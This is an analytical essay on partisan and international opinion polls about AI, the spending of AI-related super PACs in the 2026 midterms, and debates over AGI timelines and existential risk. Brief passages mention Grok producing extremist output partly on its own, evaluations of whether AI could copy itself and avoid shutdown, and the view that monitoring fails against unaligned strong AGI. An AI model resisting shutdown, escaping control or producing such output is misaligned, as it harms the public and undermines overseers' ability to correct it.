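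Questions about the government also measure opinions of whoever is in power. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. Two years later, under Trump, the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats. This reversal looks much more like a reaction to the change of president than a change of mind about AI. Annenberg's question about whether the government has done too little has the same weakness.

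AP-NORC's question about speed doesn't mention the government, yet it produced one of the largest gaps between the parties. Democrats may have additional reasons to want AI to slow down. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with four in ten Republicans. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI, innovation and the protection of workers. They disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries.

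A choice between two options can also make the public look more divided than it is. Politico asked whether AI development should pause or continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a public that wants to slow AI down without stopping it, and people with that view could reasonably choose either answer. In Politico's poll, 22 per cent of all adults didn't know, compared with 16 per cent of the right and 13 per cent of the left, so people on neither side must have been considerably less sure.

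### What the polls can't tell us about Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump's description of the danger as a hoax can't explain the party gaps in the Pew and Annenberg surveys, which ended long before he posted it on 14 September. Politico was in the middle of its survey at the time. AP-NORC and ABC News polled later and asked different questions. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, the same as Annenberg's in the summer, but one concerns the speed of development and the other concerns regulation, so comparing them doesn't show whether the remark had any effect.

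Annenberg's earlier results at least show that a large gap existed before he made it. In February and March, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little, a gap of 24 points. The gap was slightly smaller in the summer, but that figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the difference is probably noise.

There was also a lot of other AI news in September, including Amodei's call for a slowdown two days before Trump's posts. To isolate the effect of the remark, a pollster could show it to a randomly chosen half of the participants and then ask everyone the same questions. It would also help to re-interview people who had answered before 14 September. Two weeks after the posts, 54 per cent of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly, but the figure might have been higher without the remark.

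### Party loyalty and attitudes to AI

The Annenberg researchers also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans thought she would. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 22 per cent of each party expected the two to perform about the same, a far higher share than on immigration or the economy. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) treats these results as a sign of relatively low polarisation.

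A gap of 65 points is still very large, and it shows how much an answer can depend on whether the question names a politician. In the same survey, 53 per cent of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Since only 8 per cent thought Harris would have done better, at least 45 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation but didn't say she would have done better. Their party loyalty hasn't stopped them from disagreeing with their leader's approach to AI. Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, found something similar. Only 13 per cent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, and they were evenly split, at 42 per cent each, on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

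Neither party has persuaded the public that it would handle AI well. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI, according to Boston 25 News. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would do better, nearly all chose one, with 51 per cent choosing the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans. Many of them were probably expressing a general party preference more than a view about AI.

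People seem to be sorting AI companies by party. In a poll on corporate reputations reported in May by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also scored higher among Republicans. Pew found that a partisan gap had also opened over whether companies would use AI responsibly. In 2024 the parties were about level, with 60 and 59 per cent doubting that they would, but by 2026, 53 per cent of Republicans and 65 per cent of Democrats did. In the reputation poll, Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products earlier in the year. Republicans may not follow every cue from Trump, or many people may not have heard about the order.

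Trump has promoted data centres, so opposition to them is a better test of whether Republicans follow him. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share of people opposed to a new data centre in their area rose from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats. Republicans can hear about a data centre from neighbours and see its effect on their electricity bills, which makes a politician's opinion less important. Evidence about superintelligence is much harder to find, so people may depend more on political leaders when forming a view of it.

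The Talking Points Memo blog post *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* suggests that fear of extinction and hostility to data centres are separate kinds of opposition to AI. The Annenberg figures support this. Opposition to local data centres rose by almost 12 points in four months, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country fell by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. If these opinions were part of a single outlook, they should have moved together. People who dislike AI in general also have hopes for particular uses. In the spring, 57 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans expected AI to help medical research.

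How much someone uses AI predicts general pessimism about it much better than party does. In the summer survey, 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years. So did 54 per cent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 40 per cent of light users and 29 per cent of heavy users. The 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users was five times the gap between the parties. The difference cuts across parties, so it could be the beginning of a division like the one between Leavers and Remainers. But some people avoid AI because they dislike it, while others may come to like it by using it, and neither group necessarily feels any loyalty to others who do the same.

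Annenberg interviewed most of the same people twice, so its data also show how stable their opinions are. The correlation between their earlier and later answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the earlier answers were no guide to the later ones. In repeated interviews of Americans, the correlation for party identification is usually above 0.8, so opinions about AI seem less settled. But the correlation for how often people said they used AI was only 0.66, so some of the instability must come from real changes in behaviour or from careless answers.

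A political identity should also make an issue matter to people when they vote. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from late May to early June, only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two. Only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and did, which suggests that most of the 6 per cent were mainly concerned about something else, perhaps jobs or children. The poll predates the Hugging Face incident, so AI may matter more to voters now.

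These findings don't rule out political identities based on AI, because the surveys measured opinions about the technology, not people's feelings towards those who disagree with them. The evidence so far fits a public with widespread worries about AI, modest party differences and much stronger feelings about the parties themselves. AI is also unpopular. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that 26 per cent of voters viewed it favourably in an NBC News poll, where only Iran ranked lower among the subjects covered. Its unpopularity doesn't necessarily divide people, since most of them may dislike it for different reasons.

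### Ideology in Europe and elsewhere

The American party gaps might come from something specific to American politics, or people on the left might be warier of AI everywhere. To investigate this, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa in December 2025.

Participants said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, and then took part in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those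 that put innovation first about 44 per cent, a 12-point difference. Preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of left–right ideology on support for regulation or on the choice between proposals. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally favored safety most strongly. This preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. In China it was too small to be statistically significant.

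The finding is compatible with the American polls. Lundgren and Tallberg combined seven countries, where "left" and "right" mean different things, so a gap in one country could disappear in the average. They also asked whether AI requires regulation at all, and someone can believe it does without thinking the present government has done too little. Still, their results make it less likely that being on the left naturally makes people suspicious of AI. Trump's position and his party's ties to the technology industry are better explanations for the American gap.

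Politico's pollsters also surveyed Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany in September 2026. According to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, people wanted a pause in AI development whatever their politics. Digi24 calls this the majority view, but support ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in the United Kingdom. Between 30 and 40 per cent in each country preferred to continue development. More than half of adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

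European voters have received different cues. In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported the calls to slow down, though the European Union had spent much of the previous year trying to catch up in AI. European conservatives who worry about AI therefore don't have to disagree with their own side's leader as much as American ones do.

### Six factions and their money

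American campaign donors are more clearly divided over AI than voters are. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, describes six groups that shape AI politics.

| Faction | What it stands for | Part in the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| **Tech Right** | AI will bring abundance, and one federal law should replace state laws | Paid for the Leading the Future network |
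| **AI Safety** | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so its makers need binding rules now | Paid for the Public First network |
| **AI Populists** | The problem is who controls AI | Campaigned against politicians they considered too close to the industry |
| **MAGA Populists** | Trump's own supporters who distrust large technology companies | Had no fund of their own, but supplied votes against data centres |
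| **AI Ethics** | Usually puts present social harms first | Had influence but spent no money on candidates |
| **Pragmatists** | Work on the text of bills | Stayed out of campaigns |

The guide usefully separates populists who agree about the industry but belong to opposing parties. It also separates people who fear catastrophe from people who object to corporate power, two groups that journalists often combine as the "pro-safety" side. But it describes organisations, donors and activists rather than ordinary voters. A voter who dislikes data centres, hopes for a cancer cure and wants Congress to do something doesn't clearly belong to any faction.

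Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to the Leading the Future network. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife together gave another $25 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Much of the fight over regulation was therefore between people from two leading AI companies.

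Two estimates of how much the networks spent differ widely. Gage uses reports to the Federal Election Commission, which oversees elections to Congress and the presidency. A syndicated report in NDTV Profit gives Public First's own figure and a separate estimate for Leading the Future.

| Side | Federal reports up to 6 November, in Gage | Figures in NDTV Profit |
|---|---|---|
| **For light regulation** | $27.9 million | At least $54 million |
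| **For stricter regulation** | $44.4 million, including populist committees | More than $63 million, from Public First alone |
| **Total** | $72.3 million | More than $117 million |

The federal reports that Gage counts cover independent expenditures, which are mostly advertisements for or against particular candidates. They omit campaigns for state office, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida, and may also omit advertising by non-profits that discusses an issue without asking for a vote. Late filings also affect the totals. Estimates of the industry network's spending on one Senate race in South Carolina are $3.2 million, $4.1 million and $4.8 million. Differences in coverage and timing probably account for much of the discrepancy, but we can't check this until the committees file their remaining reports, due on 3 December. For now, $72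 million is best read as a minimum, and $117 million as a rough estimate of everything the two main networks spent.

Each sum is large for a single issue but modest for an American election. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and a cryptocurrency industry fund spent $166 million.

### What the midterm results show

Each network could claim a good election by counting only its wins. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, at least 41 of whom won, and Public First backed 17, ten of whom won. But Leading the Future had put much of its money into safe seats, and its network lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election. One was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline".

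The populist committees seem to have done best. Gage counts defeats for all 11 of their targets, though this includes the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because two committees targeted him. Nine of the ten people who lost were Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, and many of those Republicans would probably have lost even without advertisements about AI, as Gage also warns.

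Public First supported candidates of both parties because they favoured AI regulation, so its record offers a rough way to separate the effect of a candidate's position on AI from that of party. Its Democrats generally won in November, and most of its Republicans lost. Supporting AI regulation evidently didn't protect Republicans from the swing against their party. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom the industry preferred, beat a Republican supported by Public First.

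Primaries offer a little more evidence because the candidates belong to the same party. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee survive a primary challenge from a more left-wing Democrat. These contests don't suggest that either money or a position on AI reliably decides who wins.

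Local ballots on data centres are much better evidence of what voters think about AI's infrastructure. The industry lost 40 of the 41 that Gage counts, across ten states. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions, perhaps because it uses a different definition. No candidate's party was on these ballots, so people could vote against a data centre without helping Democrats.

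However, organisers usually arrange such votes where they expect to win, so 40 victories out of 41 don't mean that 98 per cent of American towns would vote the same way. People also oppose data centres because of noise, water use and electricity prices, and many would object to one that wasn't used for AI. The results show that opposition to AI can win votes across party lines, but they are weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence.

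### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls can be cited both for and against the claim that AI decided the election. In an NBC exit poll included in Gage's guide, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a survey by the New York Times and Siena, they ranked nineteenth among the issues. An opinion column in The Blaze (2026) reports that ranking, citing Adam Kovacevich, a former Google employee who founded a technology industry group.

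Both results can be right. A voter can call a dozen things a major factor, but when asked to rank them, few will put AI above the cost of living. The categories also overlap. A woman who votes against her senator because a data centre has raised her electricity bill could tell NBC that AI was a major factor, and then tell another pollster that her main concern was the economy. In the exit polls, almost 40 per cent of voters named the economy, and nearly a third named the state of democracy.

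The ranking is a better guide to whether AI changed who won, because a factor ranked nineteenth will rarely make someone switch parties. NBC's figure is better evidence that voters noticed AI and would listen to a candidate who raised it. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have called AI a major factor because Democratic candidates kept talking about it.

Political professionals have been less cautious. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores calls an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign", and the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes thinks the argument about beating China failed to persuade voters where it needed to. Kovacevich notes that almost all the Democrats he considers friendly to innovation won their races. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so the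 same is true of Democrats with many other opinions.

Politicians' beliefs about what decided the election may have more effect than what actually decided it. Greg Casar wants the new Democratic majority in the House to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas. Some Republicans also want stricter rules, including Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who supported state AI regulation after Leading the Future had run advertisements supporting him. Critch and Krueger's warning would be most likely to come true if Republicans like Donalds keep quiet while Democrats investigate the companies and Trump defends them, because voters would then see much more clearly which opinion belongs to which party.

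## How the quarrel over ideology compares with the debate over timelines

The quarrel over ideology and the debate over timelines overlap, but they depend on different evidence, and people who agree in one may disagree in the other. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and people were making such forecasts long before politicians took an interest. The date is the main question for forecasters, but a voter can take a side over data centres or AI billionaires without having any idea when superintelligence might arrive.

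### What a timeline has to specify

A forecast needs a capability, a date and a probability if people are to judge it later. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public figures' predictions for that year, includes both vague and precise examples. Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". He gave a date and a rough probability, but people are smart in so many ways that it is hard to say what would have made him right. The reviewer marked the prediction mostly false and noted that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Few people would call that AGI, but the definition was precise enough to show that he was wrong.

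Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did. One miss doesn't make the forecast unreasonable, since events with a 60 per cent chance fail to happen two times in five. The Brier score, a common way to mark such forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The 60 per cent forecast scores 0.36, while a forecast of 5 per cent would have scored 0.0025. Lower scores are better. Averaging them over many questions shows who forecasts well, but someone who predicts only the arrival of superintelligence never has enough results to average.

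Most people state a timeline as a median, the year by which they think the event is 50 per cent likely to have happened. But two people with a median of 2040 might give chances of 5 and 30 per cent that superintelligence arrives before 2030, and a government deciding how quickly to prepare would care more about that difference than about the median.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a fast timeline detailed enough to check against events. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research while racing a Chinese rival. AI systems fully automate coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year.

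Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews predictions Kokotajlo published in 2021 about the next five years and finds most of them accurate. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for "strong AGI" had moved to 2028, while Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen both had medians of 2031, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who judges the team's forecasts at the end of 2027 will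 therefore be testing a date that the team considered plausible but early. Lifland also accepts that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. If a story contained ten independent details that were each 80 per cent likely, the chance of all ten coming true would be about one in nine.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If a milestone took six months in the scenario and twelve in practice, the pace would be 0.5.

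| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs** | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| **Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025** | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| **Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion** | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| **Leading company's advantage over its American rivals** | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

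Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65 per cent. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule and would otherwise have dominated the result. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent.

Some of the marks are also open to dispute. SWE-bench looked like the clearest failure, but OpenAI reported later that month that many of the problems models kept failing had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. AI's progress on long coding tasks was 1.04 times as fast as the team's model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph they originally published, which contained an error. The mark of 17 per cent for how much AI speeds up AI research led to an argument on the blog Second Thoughts. A member of the AI 2027 team explained there that the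 mark was so low mainly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping at the start.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, though they published all the quantitative ones in a spreadsheet for others to check. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule but admitted that some had been easy because they described things already true in April 2025. They couldn't decide how to grade a prediction that chatbots would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user encouraged them. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users typed and partly on its own.

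In the story, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence happens roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the grade of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves the leap to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that gives mid-2028 to mid-2030. The method assumes that the first nine months are a good guide to the following years. It would fail if progress depended on a breakthrough nobody has made yet, or if machines began to speed up research sooner than in the story.

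They can soon grade the scenario's predictions for a second year. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, but the company sold shares in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. So far, as in 2025, revenue is ahead of the scenario and valuation is behind it.

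*My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, also makes predictions. It says that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and that nothing particularly scary will have happened beyond the kind of hype common in 2025. The second prediction will be hard to judge, because people frightened by the Hugging Face break-in might say it has already failed, while people who blame the break-in on negligence might not.

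### Fast and slow forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the fast end of the published forecasts. Near the slow end is a panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two main questions about AGI, which in July had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

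| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo, February** | AI that fully automates coding | 2029 |
| **Lifland, February** | AI that fully automates coding | Early 2030s |
| **Metaculus, July** | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| **Metaculus, July** | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| **Superforecasters, April–May** | AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
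| **Expert panel, April–May** | AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

Kokotajlo's date and the experts' are 21 years apart, but they are forecasts of different things. A machine might write all of a company's software in 2029 and still be worse than a good judge, teacher or diplomat at their jobs for years. Metaculus's two questions also differ in what they require. A system counts as "weakly general" if it passes a short list of tests, including an old Atari game, while the harder question also requires it to assemble a model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the second date even if the software were ready.

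The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that by 2100 most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The experts gave that an 80 per cent chance, which implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Differing definitions explain only part of the gap. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence about a year after coding is automated, and Lifland about two years after, so by their forecasts AI would meet the panel's demanding standard long before the panel expects it to.

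People can even agree about how fast the technology is improving and still have different timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone might forecast the same scores and expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks reveal little about what a machine can do at work. Epoch considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. Better benchmark results would do little to settle that disagreement.

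### What each debate is about

The quarrel over ideology includes the debate over when superintelligence will arrive, but also covers whether superintelligence would be good, what governments should do, and why people believe in it.

| | Debate over timelines | Quarrel over ideology |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | When will AI reach a stated capability? | Should anyone build it, who should decide, and whose interests does the story serve? |
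| **Evidence that can settle it** | Tests, trends and, in the end, the machine itself | Records and surveys can settle claims about influence or loyalty, but not judgements of value |
| **Who takes part** | Forecasters, AI researchers, investors | Campaigners, donors, politicians, scholars, voters |
| **Does time resolve it?** | Yes, if the forecast is precise enough | Only the factual parts |
| **Policy that follows** | How soon a safeguard must be ready | Whether to build, slow down, ban or share out |

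The history of nuclear weapons shows that time can settle a debate about when a technology will arrive without settling whether anyone should have it. In 1939, physicists disagreed about whether anyone could make an atomic bomb in the near future. The first test ended that argument in July 1945, but people still disagree about whether any country should have such bombs.

The division in the policy row is also less clear in practice than it looks. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is of little use against a machine that arrives in three, so a short timeline can rule out the remedy someone would otherwise prefer. But the timeline doesn't determine whether they want to slow its development or build it before others do.

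### Whether dates explain the political split

If dates drove the disagreement, people who agreed about the date should mostly agree about the danger and about policy. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the prediction about danger by bringing together people who disagreed strongly about how great the danger was. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts, and a worried group of 11 experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism suggested the worried experts, so neither group represents its profession.

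Over eight weeks, sceptics and worried participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10 per cent, and the worried group's was 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their estimates moved so little.

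The sceptics and the worried group largely agreed about the arrival of powerful AI. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90 per cent that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than the worried group's 88 per cent. But they expected very different things afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. For a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, a category broader than extinction, the worried group's median chance was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent.

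The two groups disagreed about dates, but mostly about how long a capable machine would take to become dominant. They may also have expected powerful AI in different decades, but a question about 2100 wouldn't reveal that. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap to starting assumptions. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

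The best question the groups found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the median pair's gap only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, but the sceptics did care more about real demonstrations than about theory. It would be worth asking the same 22 people whether the Hugging Face break-in changed their estimates, although it isn't the same as an AI copying itself.

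People who disagree widely about risk may still agree about policy. One participant in the sceptical group thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper, reaches a similar conclusion from arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. It sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, and finds that the two groups differ mainly over the causal ones. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, but the finding fits the disagreement over what happens after powerful AI arrives.

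Dates look more important in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. Forty-two per cent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can always turn off and thought talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others expected AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

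But the statement about AGI being too far away mixes a forecast with a judgement about what deserves attention. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 might still think it worth worrying about now. Field's survey used "timelines" to mean when respondents wanted AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". These preferences correlated with the two clusters, and respondents who wanted AGI soon were more confident that people could switch it off. This is evidence that beliefs about control correlate with political preferences, but it doesn't show what role expected dates play.

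About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature, since 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point that machines with different goals would seek similar means. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers to that claim. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it.

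The joint essay by the AI 2027 team and the normal-technology authors, Narayanan and Kapoor, is better evidence that people with very different timelines can support similar policies. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Kapoor and colleagues define strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

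Both teams still agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They thought existing benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, could stop being a challenge by 2027 or 2028, but they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen steeply. The teams also agreed that companies should have to disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, that whistleblowers need better protection, that governments need more technical staff, and that AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems.

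Despite this agreement, the AI 2027 team thinks monitoring and restrictions will fail against strong AGI unless somebody has also solved alignment, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect other forms of control to help manage AI. The essay also doesn't call for a ban or a pause, which would have been a harder test of their agreement. But it shows that people can agree on a useful list of laws without first agreeing on timelines.

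In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the predicted date of automation affects public opinion. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, with 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the date, and the fourth got no date. All of them then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as limits on automation and more money for AI research. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the date hardly affected support for any policy.

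Its account of worry is confusing. In one place it reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and in another that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry, perhaps because that date seemed more believable. Either way, the effect was small. This fits three earlier experiments by Zhang, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), in which making people more aware of automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers.

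These experiments concern jobs, and a predicted date for extinction might have more effect. Reading one short text is also a weak treatment compared with years of news. But the experiments still count against the idea that people would demand action if only they believed AI was close. Forecasts may also not reach the public as experts intend. In a survey of 1,026 Swedes, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that those who rated their own knowledge of AI higher tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later.

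*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, offers a rival explanation, arguing that how AI becomes a party issue will depend on who people expect to win and lose from it. That fits the American campaigns of 2026, when candidates talked more about billionaires and electricity bills than about whether superintelligence would arrive in 2027 or 2050. It also fits Trump and Sanders, who both treat superintelligence as close enough to need a policy now but want opposite policies.

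### Where the debates merge

A timeline can become a sign of group membership. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trust their peers' judgement and would take a change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. Conformity and trust are hard to separate, since people usually choose friends whose judgement they trust.

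Short timelines seem to be more than a sign of allegiance, because people who hold them do revise them. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo and Larsen each moved their median forecasts two years later and Lifland moved his four years later, and none of them left the camp that fears superintelligence. Their revisions look like ordinary forecasting. Other people evidently read more into them, because in January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed. A reader who treats a forecast as a sign of allegiance will see a later date as a retreat, although a move from 2028 to 2030 hardly changes what a government should do.

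Urgency also helps both sides of the political argument. Amodei's case for slowing down relies on what agents might do within a year, and Jay Clayton's case for racing relies on the danger of coming second. A longer timeline would weaken both arguments, since there would be less reason to hurry a treaty or to cut corners in a race. Politicians on both sides therefore have a motive to favor short timelines, and this is a reason to get dates from people who publish scores for their past predictions.

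A forecast can also change what it predicts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. O'Sullivan's "manufacture of inevitability" would work in a similar way, except that belief alone can't build a machine if the engineering doesn't work.

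Predictions can also defeat themselves. Jedlička mentions Marx, whose forecast of conflict between workers and capitalists inspired movements for and against him, and so changed the society he was describing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates of the risk, and three of them attributed this to the greater attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. To the extent that warnings had caused that attention, they had made the catastrophe seem less likely to people who were worried about it.

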